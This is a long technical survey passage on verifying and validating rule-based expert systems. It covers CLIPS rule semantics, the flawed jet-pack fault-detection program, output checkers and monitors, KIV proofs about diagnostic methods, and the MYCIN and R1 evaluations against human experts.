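However, the proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that "has large items in it" means "has only large items in it". Otherwise the program might add a 4 lb item to a bag that holds one large item and 12 small ones and may already weigh 28 lb. The second is that only these three rules put anything into a bag, so the proof doesn't cover items a cashier adds by hand. The third is that the maximum weights are right, which the store would have to check with a scale.

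### An exact meaning for CLIPS rules

The bagging proof relied on a common-sense reading of three English sentences. To prove something about a running program, engineers have to say exactly what its rules do, which depends partly on the engine that runs them. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989), in *Formal verification of AI software*, proposed "approximate semantics", a description of a rule language that is exact about some things and leaves others open. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, developed such a description for a simplified version of CLIPS, NASA's tool for writing rule-based programs.

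Let F be the set of facts that the program holds at some moment. Each rule has four sets of facts: those that must be present, those that must be absent, those it adds and those it removes. Once the engine has filled in any variables:

- The rule can fire if all the facts in "present" are in F and none of the facts in "absent" are.
- Firing the rule changes F into (F − removed) ∪ added.

Rushby and Crow left out how CLIPS selects among the rules that can fire, because including it would have meant modelling most of the engine. A proof therefore has to hold for every possible selection. Engineers can prove invariants this way, as with the grocery bags, and transition properties, which compare the facts before and after a single rule firing.

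The antibiotic adviser shows how much the choice of property matters. Rule 1 recommends penicillin if no penicillin allergy is on record, and the pharmacist's Rule 3 puts a penicillin allergy on record if the patient has reacted to amoxicillin. Consider two properties:

- Transition property: whenever a rule recommends penicillin, no penicillin allergy is on record at that moment.
- Invariant: the facts never include both a penicillin allergy and a recommendation of penicillin.

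The transition property holds whatever order the rules fire in, because Rule 1 is the only rule that recommends penicillin and it checks the record first. The invariant, which the hospital needs, can fail because Rule 1 may fire before Rule 3. Giving Rule 3 a higher priority would make the invariant true in practice, but a proof that ignores priorities can't show this.

It would help to have a quick test of whether a set of rules reaches the same result in every order. Rushby and Crow tried to adapt one from the theory of term rewriting, which studies systems that repeatedly replace one expression with another. They found that it fails if rules can require a fact to be absent. One of their counterexamples has four rules:

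- Replace a with b.
- Replace a with c.
- Replace b with d.
- Replace c with d, unless e is present.

The test looks for pairs of rules that compete for the same fact. The only pair it finds is the first two rules, and because both b and c can lead to d, it passes the whole set. But when the program starts with a and e, choosing b leads to d, while choosing c leaves it stuck at c. Priorities between rules caused the same difficulty.

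### The jet pack program

Rushby and Crow applied their method to the program for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, the same jet pack for which Lockheed checked a set of 104 rules. The unit had 24 gas thrusters and two control systems, A and B, which turned the movements of the astronaut's hand controls into commands to the thrusters. Astronauts had to deal with failures themselves. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas had written a prototype in CLIPS to find out whether AI could do this for them, based on a much simplified version of the jet pack. It worked like this:

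1. Compare the commands that each control system sends to the thrusters with the correct ones for the astronaut's input. To pitch in the positive direction, for example, system A should fire two particular thrusters and system B none.
2. If the commands are wrong, test both systems in their backup modes, starting with the one that failed.
3. If both backups work, use the system that did not fail at first. If only one works, use that one. If neither works, call for help.

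Of the 104 rules, 73 encoded the correct combinations of thrusters, so most of the program was a table written out as rules. Another 14 dealt with recovery, 7 tested the gas tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages or were used for demonstrations.

NASA had presented the program as an expert system, and Rushby and Crow had hoped to try out minimum competency requirements on it. They concluded that it was "just a program". It carried out a fixed procedure and did not search for a solution by rules of thumb, which they regarded as a hallmark of AI. They could therefore specify nearly everything it should do. They also wrote four minimum requirements that would suit any program for handling faults:

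- It detects every fault of certain kinds.
- It reports no fault that isn't there.
- It leaves the equipment working, or at least safe.
- It never makes the equipment unsafe while looking for the fault.

Next they tried to verify that the program followed its own three-step procedure, which should have been easy, but they could not even explain from the rules why the program worked. Suppose that system A has failed and the program has switched to A's backup mode. Two groups of rules can fire. One group compares the thruster commands with the table and reports a failure if they differ. The other concludes that A's backup is good, which is justified only if the first group has already run and found no difference.

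Nothing in the rules guaranteed this order. The two groups had the same priority, and the CLIPS documentation warned users not to rely on the order of such rules. The program worked only because that version of CLIPS happened to give precedence to rules that came earlier in the file. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules before the testing rules, the program declared a broken backup good without testing it. The failed verification therefore reflected a real flaw in the program, and they suggested adding a testing mode to CLIPS that puts rules of equal priority in a random order.

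They also read the code closely and ran thousands of automatically generated tests. These covered eleven kinds of input, and the program misbehaved on four of them. Their final list has eleven errors:

- If the astronaut gave no command, the program looped forever.
- If there was more than one command, it reported that everything was working, without testing anything.
- It depended on the order of its rules.
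- Four rules about the gyroscopes required the automatic system for holding the astronaut steady to be off when it should have been on.
- One rule about fuel did not check the assumption that only one thing fails at a time.
- The program could announce a joint failure of both control systems before it had finished testing them.
- The remaining five were slips with names, such as "thruster" for "thrusters", two rules with the same name, and facts that the program recorded but never used.

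The program was following its specification when it made the error with more than one command. Rushby and Crow had noticed that the real control systems accept several commands at once, which the prototype could not analyse. To avoid false alarms, they specified that in such cases the program should declare the control system sound without checking its output. They list this as an error because the astronaut would be told that all was well when the program had checked nothing. Proving that the program met its specification would not have revealed the error.

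They also disagreed with the procedure. They thought a control system that had failed in its normal mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too, so testing its backup mode first would needlessly expose the astronaut to wrong thruster firings. They considered it safer to switch straight to the other system's backup, but took the existing procedure as the specification because it was what the developers had intended. This procedure makes it doubtful that the program meets their fourth minimum requirement, that it should never make the equipment unsafe while looking for a fault.

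To make sure they understood the program, they rewrote most of it in BASIC, a simple conventional language. Without the tank and thruster tests, the original was 1,467 lines of CLIPS, not counting comments and blank lines, and their version was about 100. The BASIC version also rejected multiple commands with an error message. They had not tested every thruster combination and offered their version only as evidence that the job was an ordinary programming task.

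### Whether being less like AI makes a program provable

Rushby had written that software with the strictest requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour. But a program does not necessarily become provable as it becomes less like AI. The jet pack program had almost no AI in it, and it could have a full specification only because it was an ordinary program, yet the proof still failed.

The inference conflates the task with the way the program is built. The jet pack program had an ordinary task but was hard to analyse because steps that must happen in a fixed order were hidden in rules that had no guaranteed order. For AALPS, nobody could specify the best answer to the task, but an engineer could write the minimum requirement in one line.

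Using rules as their inventors intended may make a proof easier. According to Rushby and Crow, the exact order of firing is usually unimportant when a problem suits a rule-based program. If so, proofs that ignore the order are more likely to succeed for such a program than for one that uses rules to imitate a procedure. Cedar's proof of order independence supports this.

To prove that a program always gives the right answer, someone has to define the right answer, and where they can, a conventional program could often do the task. For tasks that need judgement, proofs are mostly limited to minimum requirements. There is little evidence for a general rule, however. Rushby and Crow studied a single program, which they called singularly unsuited to CLIPS, and they did not prove the BASIC version correct either. Rushby said only that a proof about AALPS might be feasible.

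### Checking each answer

AALPS does not need a proof about its rules to be safe. Rushby pointed out that a second program could examine each loading plan and calculate the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading. If the aircraft and its cargo have weights w₁ to wₙ at distances x₁ to xₙ from the nose, the centre of gravity is at

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Suppose an empty aircraft weighs 30 tonnes, with its centre of gravity 8 m from the nose, and the centre of gravity must stay between 7.5 and 8.5 m. The aircraft carries three 10-tonne vehicles at 4, 8 and 12 m. Fully loaded, its centre of gravity is at 480/60 = 8 m. After the crew drops the vehicle at 12 m, the centre of gravity moves to 360/50 = 7.2 m, outside the limits. The checker has to reject this plan even though the aircraft would take off safely.

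A program like this is an output checker. If engineers prove that it accepts only safe plans, and nobody can use a plan it has not accepted, then every plan in use is safe. This guarantee does not depend on AALPS, so its developers could rewrite the rules, change the engine or replace the whole planner with a neural network without invalidating it. The proof is also much shorter, since it concerns a few lines of arithmetic.

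Unlike a checker, a proof about the planner itself ensures that the planner never produces an unsafe plan. With a checker, the planner may produce one every time, and someone has to decide what to do next. On the ground, officers can ask for another plan or make one by hand. This is harder in the air, where Johnson notes that in many emergencies a pilot has no time to consider how a system reached its advice and must follow it. If a checker rejects that advice, the pilot has nothing to follow. Neither method protects against false data. If the cargo list gives the wrong weight for a tank, both the planner and the checker will use it.

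Bursuc and colleagues also relied on output checkers in their 2025 tests of language models. The proof checkers rejected false proofs, so nobody had to verify the models, but the checkers could not supply the proofs the models failed to find.

A run-time monitor does the same job while a system is operating, by checking each action before it takes effect or each signal as it passes. Cedar's engine works this way when an application submits every request to it for approval. This approach works only if nothing can bypass the monitor, and the Cedar web component with the 2026 security flaw allowed a bypass.

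The jet pack program, which compared the control systems' output with a table, was also meant to become a monitor, but it had a problem that would affect many other monitors: it approved cases that it could not judge. In one run that Rushby and Crow recorded, the astronaut's controls called for rotation and downward movement together, and the program finished without reporting a fault or making a single comparison with the table. A monitor needs a separate response for such cases. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, but switching off a jet pack's control system when it is working correctly could also be dangerous, so a warning to the astronaut might be better.

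The second problem is timing. The prototype tested one case and stopped, but a real monitor would have to run continuously. When the jet pack held an astronaut steady, it sometimes fired its thrusters in pulses of 10.6 milliseconds, three times a second, so they were on only about 3 per cent of the time. A monitor that took a reading between two pulses would detect no thruster firing and might report a failure. Rushby and Crow point out that this could not have happened on the real jet pack, where these signals were inside the control systems. But the designer of a monitor still has to decide how often it takes readings and whether one wrong reading is enough to shut something down.

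### Programs that are safe because they do nothing

A program can meet many safety requirements by doing nothing, as an antibiotic adviser with no rules would. AALPS would never unbalance an aircraft if it left all the tanks on the ground. A program for the jet pack could avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, or avoid missing faults by raising one constantly.

Either of those last two requirements is trivial to meet on its own, but a program that meets both has to distinguish real faults from imaginary ones. Johnson allowed for this by making the minimum level include what a system must do. In the grocery example, the supermarket could add that every item must end up in a bag. The program would then need a rule for opening a new bag, because the stricter rule for small items might leave a jar on the counter when every open bag is too heavy to take it.

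A program that gives each jar its own bag would now meet both requirements. Requiring as few bags as possible would rule this out, but it raises the same difficulty as AALPS. Finding the smallest number of bags is a version of the bin-packing problem, which no known method always solves quickly.

A useful requirement in between is that no two bags could be combined into one. Assume for simplicity that weight is the only limit. If the program uses n bags and no two can be combined, every pair weighs at least 30 lb together, so the bags average at least 15 lb and the groceries weigh at least 15n lb. If the smallest possible number of bags is m, the groceries fit in m bags that each hold less than 30 lb, so they weigh less than 30m lb. Therefore 15n < 30m, and n < 2m. A program that meets this requirement always uses fewer than twice as many bags as necessary, and a checker can confirm this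 by weighing the bags in pairs, without knowing m.

This guarantee depends on having a formula for how good a solution is, and nobody has one for the antibiotic adviser. The proofs about its two requirements don't show how good its recommendations are, so a hospital that wants to know would have to ask specialists.

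## Separating the reasoning method from its assumptions about the knowledge

Rushby's proof about grocery bags needed facts that appeared nowhere in the rules, such as how much a small item can weigh, and he had to supply them as he went along. In the 1990s Fensel, Schönegge and colleagues, in *Specification and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, proposed making such facts a separate part of the specification. Developers would take a general reasoning method from a library, state what it assumes about its subject, and prove that their own knowledge base satisfies those assumptions. The specification has four parts:

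- The task definition states the problem, such as finding the most plausible explanation of some symptoms.
- The problem-solving method describes how the control code should reach an answer. It includes a separate statement of what the steps achieve, which is the method's "competence".
- The domain model contains the knowledge base and a list of properties that the knowledge should have. It also contains "external assumptions", which link the knowledge to the world.
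- The adapter connects the other three parts. It translates between their vocabularies and adds whatever assumptions the method needs to be good enough for the task.

Verifying the system then takes five kinds of proof:

1. The task definition does not contradict itself.
2. The method always finishes, and its steps achieve its competence.
3. Given the external assumptions, the domain model has its listed properties.
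4. Given the adapter's assumptions, the method's competence is enough to solve the task.
5. The listed properties of the domain model guarantee everything that the task, the method and the adapter assume about the knowledge.

The proof that the competence is enough for the task has the same form as Jackson and Zave's W, S ⊢ R, with the assumptions as W, the competence as S and the task as R.

Dividing the work this way saves effort. Whoever adds a method to the library proves its competence once, and later users can rely on that proof. If a doctor then changes a rule, engineers only have to check that the domain model still has the required properties. With the antibiotic adviser, they would have to repeat the whole proof.

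### Dropping one fault at a time

Fensel and Schönegge, in *Methods to Solve the Context Dependency Problem of Problem-Solving Methods*, worked through an example from diagnosis. The task is to find a set of faults that explains all the observations and contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of the set would explain them too. The method, which they call set-minimizer, is simple:

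1. Start with the set of all possible faults.
2. If the set would still explain everything without one of its faults, delete that fault and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise, stop and return the set.

Suppose a lamp has a battery and two bulbs, A and B, and only B is lit. The knowledge base describes how working parts behave but not how broken ones do, so a broken part might do anything. A set of faults counts as an explanation if the lamp could look like this with exactly those parts broken. Set-minimizer starts by assuming that all three parts are broken, which is compatible with any pattern of light. It might then delete the battery from the set, followed by bulb B, since the remaining faults still explain what we see. It cannot also delete A, because then every part would be working and both bulbs would be lit, so its answer is that A is broken.

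This is much faster than trying every combination. A device with 30 parts has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible sets of broken parts, but set-minimizer tests at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 smaller sets. But the shortcut can make set-minimizer stop too early. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 5 g too high and has three possible faults. A bent plate would add 5 g to the reading, dirt would add 3 g, and a worn spring would take off 3 g.

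| Faults in the set | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| Plate, dirt and spring | +5 g |
| Dirt and spring | 0 g |
| Plate and spring | +2 g |
| Plate and dirt | +8 g |
| Plate only | +5 g |

All three faults together explain the reading. Deleting any one of them gives the wrong error, so set-minimizer stops at once and reports all three. This result satisfies its specified competence, which is to return a set from which it cannot delete any single fault. But it does not solve the task, because the bent plate alone explains the reading. Set-minimizer would have had to delete two faults together to find that answer.

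The scale lacks a property called monotonicity, which means that adding faults to a set never reduces what it explains. If expl(H) is the set of observations that the faults in H explain, the condition is:

if H ⊂ H′, then expl(H) ⊆ expl(H′).

The bent plate alone explains an error of 5 g, but the plate and the dirt together do not, since they would produce an error of 8 g.

If the domain model is monotonic, set-minimizer cannot stop too early. Suppose it stopped at a set X even though a smaller subset Y of X explained everything. Then X contains a fault h that is not in Y. Deleting h from X leaves a set that still contains all of Y, so by monotonicity it also explains everything. But then set-minimizer would have deleted h instead of stopping.

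The method also requires the set of all possible faults to be an explanation. If the worn spring took off 4 g instead of 3 g, the three faults together would predict an error of 4 g, and set-minimizer would have no valid set to start from.

### Assumptions found through failed proofs

Developers often learn of an assumption only when it turns out to be false and the system fails. Fensel and Schönegge suggested looking for assumptions by attempting proofs they expected to fail. They used the Karlsruhe Interactive Verifier (KIV), a theorem prover designed for conventional programs. The user guides the proof, and if KIV gets stuck, it displays the statements still to be proved.

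Fensel and colleagues had tried KIV on hill-climbing, a method for picking the most plausible hypothesis from a list without comparing them all. It starts with one hypothesis and compares it with its neighbours, which might be the hypotheses that assume one broken part fewer. If the best neighbour is more plausible, the method moves to it and repeats. Otherwise it returns the current hypothesis, which may not be the best on the list. The researchers thought they could rule this out by assuming that every hypothesis except the best has a more plausible neighbour.

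To the researchers' surprise, KIV could not complete the proof. The proof also required the more plausible neighbour to be on the list for the case at hand. Suppose X has Y as a neighbour, Y has Z as a neighbour, and each is more plausible than the one before. This satisfies the researchers' assumption, but if a test has already ruled out Y, the list contains only X and Z. Starting from X, hill-climbing finds no neighbour on the list and returns X, even though Z is more plausible. Once the researchers added the missing condition, KIV finished the proof without further help. The proofs about hill-climbing took 73 steps, 50 of which KIV chose automatically.

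Trying to prove that the method always finishes revealed another mistake. The original version moved to any neighbour that was at least as plausible as the current hypothesis, so it could go back and forth forever between two equally plausible hypotheses. The researchers changed it to move only to a more plausible neighbour. This prevents the loop, but the method now stops if the best neighbour is only equally plausible, even when there is a better hypothesis beyond it.

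With set-minimizer, KIV got stuck on this statement: if a smaller part of a set explains as much as the whole set, then removing some single fault also leaves a set that explains as much. Assuming this statement is enough to complete the proof, but it is hard to tell from a knowledge base whether it is true. Fensel and Schönegge therefore looked for a simpler condition that would imply it. They first derived the condition that no smaller part of a set ever explains as much as the whole. This completes the proof, but it also means that no fault is ever superfluous, so set-minimizer would have nothing to delete. Monotonicity, which they knew from earlier research on how much computation diagnosis requires, is far more useful. A failed proof can therefore reveal that an assumption is missing, but people still have to find a realistic one. Fensel and Schönegge warn that conditions taken directly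 from a failed proof are often too strong.

The weakest sufficient condition can be impractical to check. Hill-climbing provably needs the condition about better neighbours on the list, so no weaker condition would do. But the list changes from case to case, so nobody can confirm the condition in advance. Engineers could instead check once and for all a stronger condition, that every hypothesis is a neighbour of every other. Hill-climbing would then compare all the hypotheses in its first step, which it is meant to avoid.

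### Properties of the model and claims about the world

Monotonicity is a property of the domain model, so engineers can check it without examining the device. For the kitchen scale, a program could calculate the predicted error for all eight sets of faults and find the violation. For larger models, the form of the rules can guarantee monotonicity, for example when they are all Horn clauses that describe how working parts behave. The lamp's knowledge base also describes only working parts, so assuming that more parts are broken can only add to the patterns of light it allows.

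However, leaving out how broken parts behave can lead to absurd answers. Fensel and Benjamins's *The Role of Assumptions in Knowledge Engineering* illustrates this with a similar battery and pair of bulbs. If set-minimizer had deleted bulb A first, it would have ended with the battery and bulb B as the faults, meaning that the battery is flat and B is broken in a way that makes it light without power. This answer meets the task definition because neither fault is superfluous.

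An engineer could exclude it by adding "A broken bulb never lights" to the knowledge base, but then the model would no longer be monotonic. Bulb A being broken explains what we see, but A and B both being broken does not, because B is lit. Set-minimizer could no longer start, because all three parts being broken would not explain what we see either. The added statement is true and makes the knowledge base more accurate, but it also makes the method unusable. Checking only that the statement is true would not reveal this problem, but repeating the proof that the domain model satisfies the method's assumptions would.

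Describing faults in detail also makes the search longer. If each of 10 parts either works or is broken, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If each part can fail in three ways, there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

Fensel and Benjamins also surveyed research on diagnosis and listed the assumptions its methods rely on. Many are claims about the world, which a program cannot check, although it can check related facts about the model or the data. The table gives three of these assumptions and one from the antibiotic adviser.

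| Assumption | What a program could check | What needs evidence from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault is listed | Each part has at least one listed fault | Whether the part can fail in other ways |
| Parts interact only as the model describes | Every connection joins two parts in the model | Whether one part heats another, for example |
| The observations are reliable | Each reading is within the sensor's range | Whether the sensor is working |
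| Every allergy is on record | Nobody has left the allergy field blank | Whether the patient has an allergy that the record omits |

If the only listed fault for a bulb is that it never lights, a program that assumes the list is complete will conclude that a flickering bulb is fine. Hidden interactions are especially easy to miss because device models often come from design documents. These describe how the device is supposed to work, so they don't mention that two electronic components might affect each other through heat.

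Failed proofs do not necessarily reveal claims like these. Set-minimizer's task definition concerns what the faults explain according to the model, so the proof can succeed even if the list of faults is incomplete. Fensel and Benjamins found the claims by reading other researchers' work. Even a careful search will miss some, and Fensel and Schönegge accept that nobody can make every assumption explicit.

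Developers may be able to choose who deals with a doubtful assumption. In *Assumptions of Problem-Solving Methods and their Role in Knowledge Engineering*, Benjamins, Fensel and Straatman distinguish assumptions that strengthen the method from assumptions that weaken its goal. Fensel and Benjamins show that the assumption that there is only one fault at a time can do either. It reduces the number of hypotheses for 30 parts from over a billion to 30. Developers can strengthen the method by storing each likely combination of faults as a single fault. For example, if the four ports of a chip never fail separately, one entry for the whole chip can replace the 15 possible combinations of faulty ports. Or developers can weaken the goal by promising correct answers only when there is one fault, which leaves people to handle the other cases.

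The hospital has a similar choice with the antibiotic adviser. It could try to make W1 true by having nurses ask every patient about allergies and record the answers. Or it could promise only that the program will respect the allergies on record, and have doctors ask about others before prescribing.

### What formal specifications add and cost

Meseguer and Preece (1995), in *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications*, favoured formal specifications but acknowledged the effort they require. They compared checking a knowledge base only for contradictions to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the computer to store. That check is useful, but it does not show that the calculation is right. A formal specification allows checks specific to the subject. In medicine, engineers could check that a program never dismisses a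 life-threatening cause for being unlikely and never prescribes a dangerous dose. Engineers can look for mistakes in the specification before anyone writes the program. If the specification is in a language that a computer can run, it can also supply the expected answers for later tests.

The most obvious drawback is the work of writing the specification. Few of the languages designed for knowledge-based systems had well-developed proof techniques at the time, and proofs in general-purpose specification languages had turned out to be very laborious. Programmers mostly translated specifications into code by hand, so they still had to test the result. Meseguer and Preece also expected experts to find the notation difficult, and thought it would usually be more practical to show them an informal description. But then the experts approve one document while the proofs rely on another, and both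 the experts' review and the proofs could miss a mistake in translating between the two.

Some typical tasks could not be formally specified at all. For complicated systems, Meseguer and Preece suggested that developers might specify separate aspects instead of the whole, which is similar to Rushby's idea of proving only minimum requirements. They knew of no practical experience using formal specifications to verify or validate knowledge-based systems.

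The work with KIV did little to change that. Fensel and colleagues called hill-climbing a toy example and wanted to try something more realistic, such as the design of lifts. Propose-and-revise, a method that had been used for this task, extends a partial design step by step and repairs it whenever it violates a constraint. To guarantee a good result, Fensel and Schönegge had to assume, among other things, that every repair works and never undoes earlier progress. Other researchers had found that the method failed on many difficult lift-design problems and even on some easy ones. Fensel and Schönegge proposed requiring the assumptions only for the easier cases and leaving the rest to a slower method or a human expert.

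There is little sign that developers of working systems adopted the whole framework, although other researchers later used KIV on medical guidelines. Monotonicity is also a condition of QuickXPlain, Ulrich Junker's 2004 algorithm. It also looks for a subset that has a required property and from which nothing can be removed, but it divides the set into parts instead of always dropping one element at a time. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives a formal proof of the algorithm and reports that it is widely used, including for diagnosis and recommender systems. QuickXPlain suits problems like the one with SNOMED CT's amputated fingers, where someone wants a minimal set of statements that leads to an unwanted conclusion. In the logic that SNOMED CT uses, adding a statement never removes a conclusion, so the monotonicity condition always holds. The condition does not hold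 for the kitchen scale, so the proof would offer no guarantee there.

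## Judging a system against experts when no specification exists

Specialists can usually tell whether a program has given good antibiotic advice for a particular patient, but few could write down in advance what counts as good advice for every patient. Engineers therefore have to measure the quality of the advice by showing the program's answers to specialists and counting how many they accept. Rushby saw almost no other way to assess whether a program reaches the desired level of competency in fields like medicine, where nobody has an accurate model for calculating the right answer.

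### Why experts cannot supply the specification

*Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) summarises surveys of expert system projects from around 1991. In these surveys, 52 per cent of the systems had no documented requirements, and 43 per cent used a prototype, an early working version, to define what the system should do.

One reason is that people are bad at describing how they do skilled work. Rushby cites Cooke and McDonald, who found ample psychological evidence for this. They also observed that the notation a programmer intends to use influences what the programmer learns from the expert. For example, a programmer who plans to write if-then rules will tend to describe the expert's knowledge as if-then rules, whether or not the expert thinks in them.

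Even a task with clear physical constraints can have this problem. R1 was a rule-based program that worked out how to assemble VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers chose from about 420 components, so most orders were unique. R1 had to add whatever was missing from an order and decide where each part would go. The constraints were concrete, such as whether a cable would reach, and Digital had manuals on the subject. But McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recalls that the manuals and the experts had left out a lot. His first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules. For two parts of the job, the experts swore that they had told him everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as conventional code. They were wrong, and he later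 had to replace that code with rules.

### Specifying first or building by trial

In the 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether to accept this way of working. Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks named the two methods SPIV ("specify, prove, implement, verify") and RUDE ("run, understand, debug, edit"). They thought that most AI programs had to be built by the RUDE method, and they wanted to make it more disciplined. Alan Bundy, who worked on automated reasoning in Edinburgh, was among those who wanted AI to rely on techniques with exact logical descriptions.

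The best argument for building a program by trial is that experts often remember what they know only when they see the program get something wrong. McDermott found that each mistake R1 made prompted an expert to explain the problem and several related matters, so he could usually add several rules at once. He concluded that any attempt to write such a program another way would fail.

Digital also learned from using R1 that it had been mistaken about what it wanted. It had commissioned the program largely to add missing components to incomplete orders, which were about 20 per cent of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made R1 less useful. When the factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a plan for the parts it had. A specification from 1978 would have required R1 to add the missing parts,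 and a proof would have confirmed that it did. McDermott and two colleagues corrected the program in less than a person-month.

Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who complained that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. If programmers add a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules don't handle, the program's behaviour usually becomes hard to predict. Lydiard adds that programmers often fail to record the assumptions behind their decisions, which makes the program hard to maintain.

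To recognise a bug, an expert must apply some standard of correctness. If nobody writes that standard down, a second expert may apply a different one and undo the first one's corrections. If the program counts as its own specification, none of its answers can be errors, yet according to Tsai and colleagues, some people argued for treating a constantly changing prototype this way.

McDermott's experience supports a position between the two. Adding rules one at a time had made R1's knowledge base convoluted, so in 1980 he and three colleagues rewrote it in a new version of the programming language. The new program could do more with about 500 rules than the old one could with 750. They eliminated about 150 rules simply by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. They could organise the knowledge only after trial and error had uncovered it. Developers could write a specification at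 the same stage, before releasing the program. The "spiral" methods that Lydiard describes allow for this by repeating the cycle of specification, design, coding and checking several times, though someone still has to judge whether the knowledge is any good.

### MYCIN and its eight judges

The best-known attempt to judge a system fairly against experts concerned MYCIN, the expert system for infections. In an earlier evaluation, the judges knew they were rating a computer program and disagreed about the best treatments, so the results were hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second attempt, which tested how well MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis before anyone had identified the organism responsible.

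A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases from a hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on it without modifying the program. They gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. All eight could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. Including MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

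The researchers then put the prescriptions into a standard format and a random order, and sent them to eight meningitis specialists at other institutions. These judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, they wrote down their own treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two ratings both counted as acceptable.

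| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
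| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

No human prescriber scored more than 62.5 per cent, so MYCIN's 65 per cent is a better result than it would seem on its own. But its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The results are good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on these cases, but not that it was better than the best of them.

Nobody came close to 100 per cent because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges added chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable, so the case counted against MYCIN in the third column.

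Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified, a standard that didn't depend on opinion. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who treated the patients ever failed this test. But in six of the eight cases where those doctors gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough. A program could get a perfect score on this test by prescribing every antibiotic to everyone, so the researchers also needed judges to take account of side effects and overprescribing.

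The test used only ten patients because judging 100 prescriptions for complicated cases takes a long time. Rushby reports that in an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, the experts took a year to return all the forms. MYCIN also worked from summaries that people had written for the study, so the results don't show how well it would have done if a busy doctor had entered the data and perhaps overlooked a symptom. Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical environment.

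### Choosing whom to agree with

Rushby distinguishes two possible "gold standards" for a test like this: the objectively correct answer, and the answer that experts give when they have the same information as the program. The correct answer may be unobtainable, for instance if only an autopsy would reveal it. But when engineers have an accurate model of a machine, they can introduce a fault into a simulated circuit, give the symptoms to the diagnosis program and check whether it identifies the fault. A computer can run as many of these tests as they like.

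If experts have to be the standard, Rushby recommends that everyone agree at the start on which experts to use and what score is good enough. If experts agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time, he considers it inappropriate to expect a program to agree with any one of them 90 per cent of the time. It may also be fairer to compare the program with the people who currently do the job, who may be less skilled than the experts.

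Experts may also agree with each other and still be bad at the task. Rushby describes a study by the psychologists Dawes and Corrigan of how well people could predict university students' grades. The score is the correlation with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless:

| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Formula fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
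| Formula with random weights | 0.51 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Formula fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

The formulas multiply each piece of information by a weight and add the results. Even formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges, so an expert system that reproduced the judges' predictions exactly would also have done worse than these formulas. Rushby suggests that where such a formula works reasonably well, developers should require a knowledge-based program to beat it by a significant margin. These formulas work best when a higher value of each input always favours the same outcome, so they would be less suitable for choosing antibiotics, where an allergy can rule out an otherwise ideal drug.

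Disagreement among experts also affects evaluations of medical language models. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging a model's replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own criteria, such as whether the reply tells the user to seek emergency care. One version of the test keeps only criteria on which several doctors agreed. This makes the scores more reliable, but a model could get a perfect score and still give advice that half of all specialists would reject, because this version omits the disputed points. The MYCIN study included such points, so its top score of 65 per cent is hard to interpret without the human scores for comparison.

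### R1's fifty orders

Digital's test of R1 was less careful. In October and November 1979, the company gave the program its 50 most recent orders in batches of ten. McDermott reports that six experts checked the results, though Rushby says twelve. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the errors and reran the failed orders with the next batch. R1 made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that the company's human configurers did not normally work out. The experts were extremely impressed and recommended that Digital start using the program. People at the company expected it to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon.

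R1 did much worse. Rushby reports that a year later a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed R1's detailed layouts.

McDermott's figures suggest that only some of these changes corrected mistakes by R1. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five causes: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data that people gave R1, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three are faults in the knowledge base. If each report concerned a different order, these faults affected about 24 per cent of orders (three-fifths of 40 per cent). That is well below 40 to 50 per cent, but more than twice the error rate that people had expected.

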